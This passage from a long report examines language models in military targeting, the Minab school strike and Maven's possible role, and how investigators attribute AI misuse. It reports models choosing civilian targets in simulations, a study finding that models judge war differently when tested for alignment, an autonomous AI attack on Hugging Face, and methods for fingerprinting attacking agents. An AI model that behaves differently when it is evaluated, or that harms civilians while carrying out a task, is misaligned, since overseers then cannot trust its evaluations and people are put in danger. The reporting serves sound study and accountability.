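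Models do much better when asked only what a rule says. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on American military law and ethics, and GPT-4o scored 95 percent. But the same model chose civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's runs. A good exam result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave over a long series of decisions.

Recognising civilians in pictures is a separate problem. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models marking targets in drone images often included civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, although the testers did not specifically measure accuracy.

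### Are they wrong half the time?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that language models are too unreliable for any part of targeting. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, made the argument in March 2026 in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East War* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026). She said that models fabricate answers, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and are unlikely to cope with situations unlike their training data, which are constant in war. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, especially under time pressure, so having an officer approve each target is a weak safeguard. She concludes that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support.

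Her numbers are the weakest part of the argument. In an August interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she gave the range as 30 to 60 percent. Those numbers match the tank-recognition rates of Maven's vision software, and in the spring she had told PBS that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30 percent in some situations. If the August range came from Maven's vision software, it doesn't apply to language models.

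Language models also do badly on some tests. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. But a model in Maven can look up a radar's position in a database, which is much safer than recalling it from training. The nearest thing to a check on newer models is the work by Li and colleagues, in which the best models broke the rules 8 to 15 percent of the time. That test measures legal judgement, so it doesn't give an error rate for targeting either. No public figure exists for how often Claude, Grok or ChatGPT has been wrong inside Maven.

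Khlaaf's claim about unfamiliar situations also looks too strong for current models. In Anthropic's simulator, models wrote working flight code even though the conditions changed at every launch. Still, a coat of dull paint cut the best model's hit rate from 47 to 8 percent, so she is right that modest changes can cause large failures.

Her conclusion doesn't depend on a 50 percent error rate, however. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. If a model had made serious mistakes about 1 percent of them, ten targets would have been affected, and the outcome would have depended on whether someone caught the mistakes. The main disagreement is therefore about human checking. Decision support is different from an autonomous weapon when an officer has an hour and the original documents, because he can correct a bad summary. He can't do much in 20 seconds, which is reportedly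 all some Israeli soldiers had to validate a target in Gaza, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related point that the legal problem does not come from error rates alone.

Supporters of AI in targeting compare it with overworked people. Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using it to help select targets because it can go through far more data than humans can. People also make terrible mistakes without chatbots. In one case cited in Lawfare, an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. A fair test would give two groups of officers the same intelligence, give only one group a model, and count the errors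 in each. None of these researchers did that, so it remains possible that a well-supervised model reduces mistakes.

### Testing for war

Most tests of language models are short, run without time pressure, and involve one person or none. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the model together with its data, the screen, the officers, their commander and the pace of work. A model that answers well in a laboratory could fail in a headquarters because nobody has time to read the answer. Shoker once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and she and Dorsey write that AI companies don't test models for military decision support when determining whether they are safe to sell.

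Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses this problem, as its title indicates. If the effect is large, even a well-designed trial could mislead officers about how a model will behave in use.

The Pentagon has given itself little time to test how useful and reliable new models are. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June kept the 30-day deadline and called for AI to be reliable, but did not name an office to ensure this or provide money for it. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but they expect that rushed testing will eventually slow it down, because officers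 stop using tools whose failures they can't predict.

One encouraging result comes from an Army exercise in which, the Pentagon says, an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilians in an area by 97 percent. No outside party has verified this figure, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that it measures time saved, not whether the information was right. The office responsible, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, so it has fewer staff to check the time saved or the accuracy of the information.

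Measuring a real error rate would require reviewing strikes afterwards. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by Hendrix and colleagues, asked how accurate the lists of Iranian targets remained after planners moved on from the most important ones. He also asked whether AI tools should be evaluating the strikes, as The Washington Post's sources said they were. If a model working from an outdated record describes a building as a barracks, and a model using the same record later reports that the barracks was destroyed, the review will count the strike as a success.

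## Did AI cause the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed about 157 people, most of them children. Most of the evidence points to a human mistake that software then helped to pass along, though critics quickly blamed AI. The record that wrongly marked the school as a military site predates chatbots. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that the Maven Smart System recommended the site for the first day and that some officers trusted the system too much. Claude was running inside Maven at the time, though nobody has published evidence that Claude handled the school's record.

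### The strike and the dead

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its account in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first missile hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor shortly afterwards, where children had moved. The Associated Press reports in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the mistake lay in the choice of target, and the missiles were not stray shots at the military base next door. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound.

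Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty and Minab's prosecutor both gave 156. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) breaks the prosecutor's figure down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, but these add up to 155.

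The Iranian government and state media have mostly given higher numbers. In March, Tehran put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). Sources disagree about whom the figure of 168 includes. The Associated Press, citing Iranian state media, gives it as the total death toll, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites the same media for 168 children plus 14 teachers. The UN and Amnesty figures are probably closest to the true toll, since they nearly match those of a local prosecutor who had no reason to understate it. However, they may all come from the same local lists of names, and the Associated Press notes that there has been no final count.

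### An unpublished investigation

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. ProPublica reports that the next day Bellingcat's open-source investigators said they had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Shalev notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The White House has rejected the UN's findings, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

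The Pentagon opened a formal investigation by 12 March, and by 19 June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a release date.

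Almost everything known about the inquiry's findings therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times. All four outlets report outdated intelligence, which makes that claim credible. But the outlets may have talked to some of the same people, and officials might blame a contractor's software or another agency's database to protect their own careers.

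### How the school reached the strike list

The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and The New Arab reports that images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). It also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

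American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes the central target database as a system from the 1980s that relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI played any part in the error. The military had the same problem before it had Maven, when some of its target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

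One analyst did notice the change and in 2019 logged remarks about the site in a digital tool that did not feed the target database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. A source told CNN that a "surveillance tool" had picked up the changes, so image-analysis software may have spotted them before the analyst did. If so, AI identified the school correctly and an office failed to pass the information on. A commercial chatbot can't have been involved in that detection, because ChatGPT did not come out until 2022.

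#### The warnings

Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. Bloomberg's sources, whose account Torpey relays, instead said that some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is not clear why they expected this.

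If both accounts are about Maven, they are hard to reconcile, because in one officers dismissed an alert and in the other they relied on an alert that never came. CNN's sources may have meant a separate program that analysts use earlier in the process. Software can flag a ten-year-old record without AI by comparing two dates.

#### Maven's recommendation

The Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. No source describes AI being used at any other step. The public accounts don't specify whether Maven recommended the school building separately or the whole compound as one site, or which part of Maven produced the recommendation. That part could have been a ranking algorithm that involved no language model.

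Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude was used in Maven to scan and summarise relevant documents. If an officer had asked it to summarise the Minab file, which listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Claude would most likely have repeated that false description. The summary might also have looked more trustworthy than the original record because it was newer and better written. But this is a guess about how Claude could have contributed, and there is no report that anyone made such a request.

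The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It seems to have confused the number of targets struck with the number Claude suggested, which The Washington Post's sources put in the hundreds. Even if The Decoder's figure were right, it wouldn't show that Claude suggested the school.

The poor accuracy of Maven's computer vision has little bearing on the Minab strike, because the building's location was already on file and no vision program had to find it. Some coverage of the strike mentions this accuracy, which Air Force Times contrasts with 84 percent for human analysts.

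#### Approval and launch

According to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, and reviewers normally recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether the target went through "target vetting", an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

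The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not look at the site either. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was outside the inquiry, but he is very likely right, because commanders approve such strikes and no source claims that software ordered this one. His statement doesn't show how long the person looked at the file or what was in it.

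The UN mission's finding about the point of impact suggests that the missiles flew where their operators intended. There was no reason to use a language model to guide them.

### The case that people were to blame

Albergotti's article gives the fullest version of the "humans, not AI" account. It appeared on 18 March, six months before Bloomberg's sources described overreliance on Maven, and draws on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said that the Minab compound would have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. By their account, people gathered the intelligence, read the satellite images and missed the new walls.

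Much of this is right. Later reporting confirmed that the record was out of date and added that the analyst's note had been lost, which is another human and organisational failure. Lawfare also cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

It is also quite possible that the school would have been hit without any AI. The compound next to it was a Revolutionary Guards naval base, which war planners might have put near the top of any target list. If the database listed the school as part of that base, planners working with paper maps could have made the same mistake.

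Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That is true of an AI tool with internet access and instructions to check, but Maven contained plenty of AI on 28 February and did not catch the mistake. A model on a top-secret network probably can't search the public web, so the school's website would have helped only if someone had added it to the system.

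Palantir takes a similar position. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already caught some. The officers who had expected Maven to do this were therefore wrong about what the product did at the time, although such a check was technically possible.

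The "humans, not AI" account explains where the false record came from but not why so many people failed to catch it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He had also warned, in Albergotti's article, that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. Both remarks fit what Bloomberg's sources later described.

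### Faster strikes and total errors

Opinio Juris accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence behind the strike, but argues that AI systems can amplify existing failures. The most obvious way is by speeding up targeting. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation.

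Suppose, for illustration, that a staff without AI carries out 100 strikes and picks the wrong target 1 percent of the time, which means one mistake. A second staff uses AI, carries out 1,000 strikes and picks the wrong target 0.5 percent of the time. It makes five mistakes despite halving the error rate, because it carries out ten times as many strikes. To make no more mistakes than the first staff, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1 percent.

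The example assumes, in the software's favor, that accuracy improves as the pace rises, but accuracy could easily get worse. If the reviewers have 500 working hours before the first launch, they can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only half an hour on each of 1,000. Half an hour is enough to read a file and agree with it, but it may not be enough to find a second satellite image, notice a new wall and telephone the agency that owns the record.

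A good objection to the example is that it compares forces that carry out different numbers of strikes. Suppose both staffs intend to hit the same 1,000 targets, and the slower one takes ten days. The slower staff, with its 1 percent error rate, makes ten mistakes and the faster staff still makes five, so the software has halved the harm. The argument about speed therefore depends largely on whether the software adds strikes that would never have happened or only makes the same strikes happen sooner.

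A slower campaign gives a force more time to learn from its mistakes, even if the total number of strikes is the same. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A force carrying out 100 strikes a day could have stopped that evening and rechecked every old record among its remaining 900 targets. American forces had already struck much of the first day's list by the time officers could have acted on the mistake.

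Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This suggests that the software increases the number of strikes. Feldstein also thinks that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still striking American forces in the region almost nine months after the war began, so the war offers little support for the argument that fast targeting saves lives because a heavy opening attack may shorten a war.

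### What would settle it for the real campaign

The invented percentages can't be replaced with real ones yet. American forces are known to have hit at least one wrong target among the first 1,000, which gives a minimum error rate of 0.1 percent for that day. The true rate could be far higher. Minab made the news because so many children died there, but a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a barracks might not have.

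A proper estimate would start with a random sample of the strikes. Investigators would compare each site with information from outside the original target file, such as recent commercial images, local records and witness accounts. They would have to separate strikes on misidentified targets from strikes on correctly identified ones that killed too many bystanders, because better data would prevent only the first kind. They would then need the same figures for a comparable campaign without Maven. They would also need to check the CSIS estimate that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in the first 24 hours, because the comparison depends on how many targets the military would have hit without it.

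Useful evidence about Minab would show which Maven function recommended the site, whether that function called a language model and, if so, what text the model received and returned, and how long each reviewer had the file open. The Pentagon could also run an experiment by giving two groups of officers the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, showing only one group Maven's recommendation, and counting how many in each group asked for a newer picture.

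## How can harm be traced to a model and its user?

Attributing an attack to AI usually involves three questions: whether anyone used a model and which one, who the user was, and whether the attack would have happened without the model. Each requires different evidence. Anthropic could read much of what the Yemeni rocket team typed and still not name the team. The Pentagon can presumably name every officer who was logged in to Maven before the Minab strike, but it may not know whether a language model changed anything they did.

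### Was a model used, and which one?

A language model contributes text or code to an attack, so the best evidence is a stored copy of the user's requests and the model's answers. Who has a copy depends largely on how the user accessed the model.

| Route | Where the text may be stored | Who could give it to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | The maker's servers; the user's phone or laptop | The maker, or police who seize the device |
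| Developer interface | The maker's servers, unless the contract rules out storage; the customer's own logs | The maker or the customer |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller's servers; the customer's own logs | The reseller or the customer, and sometimes the maker |
| Classified deployment | The government's secret networks | The government |
| Open-weight download | The user's own machine, if he saves it | The user, or whoever captures the machine |

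Many business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the maker keeps neither their requests nor the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required requests and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the stored text stays with Amazon. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected and that Anthropic was backing away from the rule by September.

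A thirty-day retention period would often be too short anyway. An engineer who has a model write steering software in March may not fly the drone until autumn. Anthropic can keep conversations longer if its automated systems flag them, but that helps only if the systems flagged the code as weapons work at the time.

According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot observe its models once the Pentagon has deployed them on classified networks. If so, only the government can find out what officers asked Claude before a strike.

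#### Craters and fragments

Investigators at a strike site can often identify the weapon, and sometimes the factory that made it, from metal, explosive residue and circuit boards. But neither the debris nor the crater shows whether an analyst took the coordinates from a file or a chatbot put them at the top of a list, because the text that influenced the decision was never stored in the weapon.

Guidance software is a partial exception, because a memory chip that survives the blast may contain code. That code is usually in a form meant for the processor, without the comments and variable names that might suggest a model wrote it. If a drone carried a language model on board, as the Russian team planned, investigators might recover the model's file and match it to a published open-weight model. They still couldn't tell from that file that Claude had helped write the software around the model.

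Attacks on computers leave much better traces, because the model's words and commands reach the victim's system. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require an attacking AI agent to write something, such as a change record, before it can obtain something like a password. Their software then compares the wording with samples from known models. It picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time, using the name the model gave for itself when that was usable. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became uninformative, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

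The method can identify a model only from a list of known candidates, and only if the model interacts with the defender's system. People hit by a missile can't use it to identify the model that helped plan the strike, because they have had no contact with that model.

#### The wrong name on the screen

Even a user's complete chat history can point to the wrong model. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, had silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with China's military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anyone who seized that customer's laptop would conclude that Kimi had done the analysis. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests, including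 those of an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence.

A service can also use a different model from the one it advertises. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access and sent its customers' requests to another model. A former fighter who remembers using Claude may therefore have seen that name on the screen while using a different model.

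Investigators also need to know which version of a model produced an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of the version, its settings and the documents it used. Without this record, an investigator who puts an officer's question to the current model may be testing a different system. Even the same version can answer differently the second time. The documents matter because they may contain the error, as with the outdated record of the Minab school.

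### Who was using it?

Actor attribution means working out which person, group or state was behind an account or an act. In a 2016 paper on cyberattacks, the cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin distinguished three levels of attribution: the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Identifying the responsible party involves legal and political questions as well as facts. An AI company starts near the machine level, with an account, an internet address and a means of payment.

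One account may carry requests from several people. In a biology case, Anthropic traced an account to a reseller that was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some requests also come through stolen access keys. One French-speaking hacktivist used such keys for a month-long campaign, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

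To get from an account to an actor, companies combine several kinds of clue:

- **Infrastructure.** Two of three related surveillance operations in China used the same commercial VPN exit point. A VPN service has many customers, so this is weak evidence on its own.
- **Language.** In another Chinese case, the user's report templates had a heading for each target's *zhuashou*, or "grab handle". The Communist Party's United Front Work Department uses this term for leverage over a person. Many millions of people write Chinese, but few would put that heading in a form.
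- **Targets.** An interest in Taiwan's air defences points to a country more than to an office.
- **Stated affiliations.** One user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Such remarks can be honest slips or lies, like the anti-torpedo designer's claim to work in the American defence sector.

Evidence from outside the account is especially valuable, because the user is unlikely to have planted it to mislead the AI company. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a commercial surveillance platform. The platform closely matched one described in a sales brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files and written about in 2023. Anthropic concluded that the user was working for, or on behalf of, the company in the brochure.

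#### High, medium and low confidence

Analysts attach confidence levels to such conclusions. *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, gives typical definitions. High confidence means that the judgement rests on good information from several sources, most or all of them trustworthy, with little or no conflict between them. Moderate (or medium) confidence means that the information is credible and the interpretation plausible, but there isn't enough corroboration for high confidence. Low confidence generally means that the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful origin.

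A confidence level describes how good the basis for a judgement is, not how likely an event is. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the American intelligence agencies' rules for their analysts, assigns percentages to words about likelihood ("likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent) but not to confidence levels. It also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. High confidence can be misplaced, as it was in 2002 when American agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its chemical and biological weapons programmes.

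Anthropic can link accounts using its own records, but to tell a government contractor from an official it usually needs to know about employment or payments outside its platform. In one Chinese surveillance case, it had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor and not a state body. In a case about recruiting informants in Syria, it had low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. In its descriptions of the six weapons cases, Anthropic writes that it "assesses" who the users were, but gives no confidence level.

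#### Skill as a clue

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that for decades investigators treated sophisticated hacking as a sign of state involvement and crude hacking as a sign of amateurs. This made sense because skilled people were scarce and expensive, and governments could pay them. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal. Its cases include a Chinese group with at least two undergraduate members that had Claude search for security flaws around the clock. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown.

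The same reasoning undermines Anthropic's use of "state-grade" to describe the methods of the Chinese microwave-weapons team. Anyone can get formal analytic methods from a language model, so the seniority of the team's intended readers is now better evidence of a state connection.

Skill in physical work still helps show what backing a team has. Claude can write flight software for a student, but it can't supply rocket fuel, a test range or permission to launch. The Yemeni team's test launch is therefore a better clue to powerful backing than its code.

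### How much did the model contribute?

Causal attribution means working out whether, and how far, the AI's output contributed to a harm. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking. They use a measure called the attributable fraction:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the chance of the harm with AI, and p0 is the chance without it.

Suppose that 1,000 similar groups each plan an attack with a chatbot's help and 150 succeed, so p1 is 0.15. If 100 of the same 1,000 groups would have succeeded without a chatbot, p0 is 0.10. The attributable fraction is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.15, or one third, which means the chatbots account for 50 of the 150 successful attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones for any armed group.

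The formula doesn't identify which 50 attacks the chatbots made possible. If chatbots only help, there is a one-in-three chance that any given one of the 150 attacks would have failed without them. But bad advice can also ruin an attack. If chatbots cause 20 of the 100 attacks that would have succeeded to fail, and help 70 succeed that would have failed, the total is still 150 and the formula still gives one third, but 70 of the 150 attacks, or 47 percent, depended on a chatbot. One third is therefore the minimum chance that a successful attack depended on a chatbot.

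#### Why p0 is almost never known

The attributable fraction is very sensitive to p0. If p1 is 0.15, the fraction is two thirds when p0 is 0.05, but only about 7 percent when p0 is 0.14. p0 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same group planning the same attack both with and without a chatbot. A group without a chatbot could still use a search engine, a manual, an experienced trainer or another company's model.

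The attributable fraction therefore depends on what "without" means. If groups that lost Claude could switch to an open-weight model and still succeed 14 percent of the time, Claude's attributable fraction would be 7 percent, but the fraction for language models as a whole would still be one third. The smaller figure is useful to a company estimating how much a ban would achieve, and the larger one to a government asking whether the technology has made attacks more common.

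Comparing groups that use chatbots with groups that don't is misleading. Boko Haram's factions had laptops, money and foreign trainers, which could make them more dangerous even if the chatbots were useless. Researchers who compared them with a poorer group would underestimate p0 and attribute the difference to AI.

The calculation also needs a time limit. Suppose a team would take five years to build a guided rocket alone but only two with Claude. With a three-year limit, researchers would attribute the whole rocket to Claude, but with a ten-year limit they would attribute none of it, because the team would have built the rocket by then anyway. The ten-year limit leaves out the three-year difference in when the team gets the rocket, which could matter a great deal to the people within its range.

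The fraction also isn't a share of the blame. If an attack needs both a chatbot's instructions and a foreign trainer's explosives, each has an attributable fraction of 100 percent, because the attack would fail if either were missing. In military targeting, the fraction can be negative. If officers using AI hit the wrong building less often than they would have without it, p0 is larger than p1, and the software has prevented more errors than it caused.

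Controlled trials of uplift can estimate p0, but only for harmless stand-in tasks. For real weapons teams, the closest thing to an experiment is a ban, which takes the model away and may slow the team's work. But once the ban takes effect, the company can no longer observe the team.

### What stays out of public view

The public cases aren't a fair sample of how armed groups and armies use models. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Suppose 10 weapons teams use one company's model and 40 use a rival's. If the first company detects half of its teams and the rival detects a tenth, the first will report five cases and the rival four. Readers would wrongly conclude that weapons teams prefer the first company's model. The number of military cases in their makers' threat reports is therefore a poor basis for ranking Claude and ChatGPT.

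Governments have the most information about authorised use, but they classify nearly all of it. Officials often have a reason for releasing what they do, as with Stanley's court statement about Grok. A government accused of hitting the wrong building has less reason to publish its software's logs.

Some armed groups may boast about using AI to impress recruits or frighten enemies, while others may hide useful methods to keep their accounts open. Company reports miss users who run open-weight models on their own machines, unless they also use a hosted model, as the Chinese air-defence researcher did.

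The public record therefore overrepresents careless users, novel cases and American models hosted by their makers. It is much better evidence that something has happened than of how often it happens. In the biology section of its report, Anthropic describes searching 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and finding about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar count for weapons engineering, with the search method explained, would help outsiders more than another striking case.

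### Would better records help?

The most useful reform for military targeting would be to log each request, recording the user's words, any documents the software fetched, the answer, the model version and the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the text assembled for the model is usually lost after the request unless someone has arranged to save it. A defence ministry could keep these logs on its own networks without giving anything to the model's maker. The logs would attract spies because they would reveal what officers were looking for, but the target lists already on those networks pose the same risk.

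The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

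AI companies, however, may be moving toward keeping fewer records. Anthropic says its new system will eventually give businesses the privacy of zero data retention while still checking for misuse, and Willing reports that OpenAI announced something similar in August. Such checks could stop some misuse as it happens. But if the companies keep no text from requests that pass the checks, investigators will have no text to examine when a request that the checks missed contributes to an attack.

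#### Access for investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun group investigators by the evidence they can access. The maker has the model's internals and training data. The organisation using the model has the logs, instructions and documents. An outsider has only the inputs and outputs and must ask for anything more, and there is no standard procedure for doing so. Outsiders investigating a secret strike don't even have the outputs.

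In a case like Minab, the military's own logs would probably be enough to determine whether a language model had handled the target. Cleared staff from a legislature or an inspector general's office could examine the logs without publishing them and report the finding, which would reveal little of use to an enemy.

United Nations panels and other outside investigators of illegal weapons programmes have traditionally worked from recovered hardware and public sources. If they obtain a laptop containing guidance code, they could send AI companies a few distinctive lines and ask them to search their records for a match. This would work only if the company had kept the text and an engineer hadn't rewritten the code too much.

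*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting such clues, called "canaries", in advance. A simple canary is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code. An authorised body puts it where an AI agent will read it, then asks model companies to search their logs for a short period around that time. A navy could, for instance, publish a web page about a ship that doesn't exist. If a program like the Iranian handbook compiler collected the page and sent it to a hosted model, the model's maker could search for the ship's name and find the account. Chocron and colleagues tested the method on communication, web and hacking agents, but not on this use, and it can't trace models that people run on their own machines.

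#### Sharing and incident databases

AI developers and victims each tend to have only part of the evidence. In 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. Chocron and colleagues recount that the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

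Sharing information between AI companies also matters because one company's records can be incomplete. Operators of one platform that Anthropic investigated had programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records alone would show the harmless requests but not the dangerous ones. But shared tips can also spread mistakes. If a thief uses a customer's stolen API key, several companies might ban the innocent customer. And if four companies blame the same group after reading one company's tip, their conclusions all rest on the same piece of evidence.

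Public databases of AI incidents need more care about causation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, states that chatbots directly facilitated terrorism, "resulting in deaths and material damage", and calls the AI's role "pivotal". This text is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Even Juelich's interviews don't measure how much the chatbots added. Because a program produces such entries by interpreting news articles, counting them is not a reliable way to estimate deaths caused by AI.

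A better entry would grade the evidence for the model, the user and the effect separately. For Boko Haram, it could record that former members named several chatbots, that the evidence for the factions' involvement is fairly strong, and that no one knows how many deaths would not have happened without AI.

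## Who is legally responsible?

The law of war has no special rules for language models, but its ordinary rules cover any strike in which one was used. If the strike is unlawful, the state whose forces carried it out is responsible, regardless of what software ranked the target. Convicting a person is much harder, because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and holding the company that supplied the model legally responsible is even harder.

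An invented case helps show where each rule applies. A captain in an operations centre receives a list of 60 buildings ranked by a language model. The seventh is recorded as an army communications centre, but a developer turned it into flats two years ago. A recent satellite image, which the captain could open with one click, shows balconies and a playground. The aircraft will not take off for four hours. The captain looks at the entry for eight seconds and approves it, and the bomb kills 20 residents.

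### The rules on attack

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, contains much the same rules on attack.

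The flats were clearly a civilian object. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction, but a separate rule governs how hard an attacker must try to avoid such a mistake.

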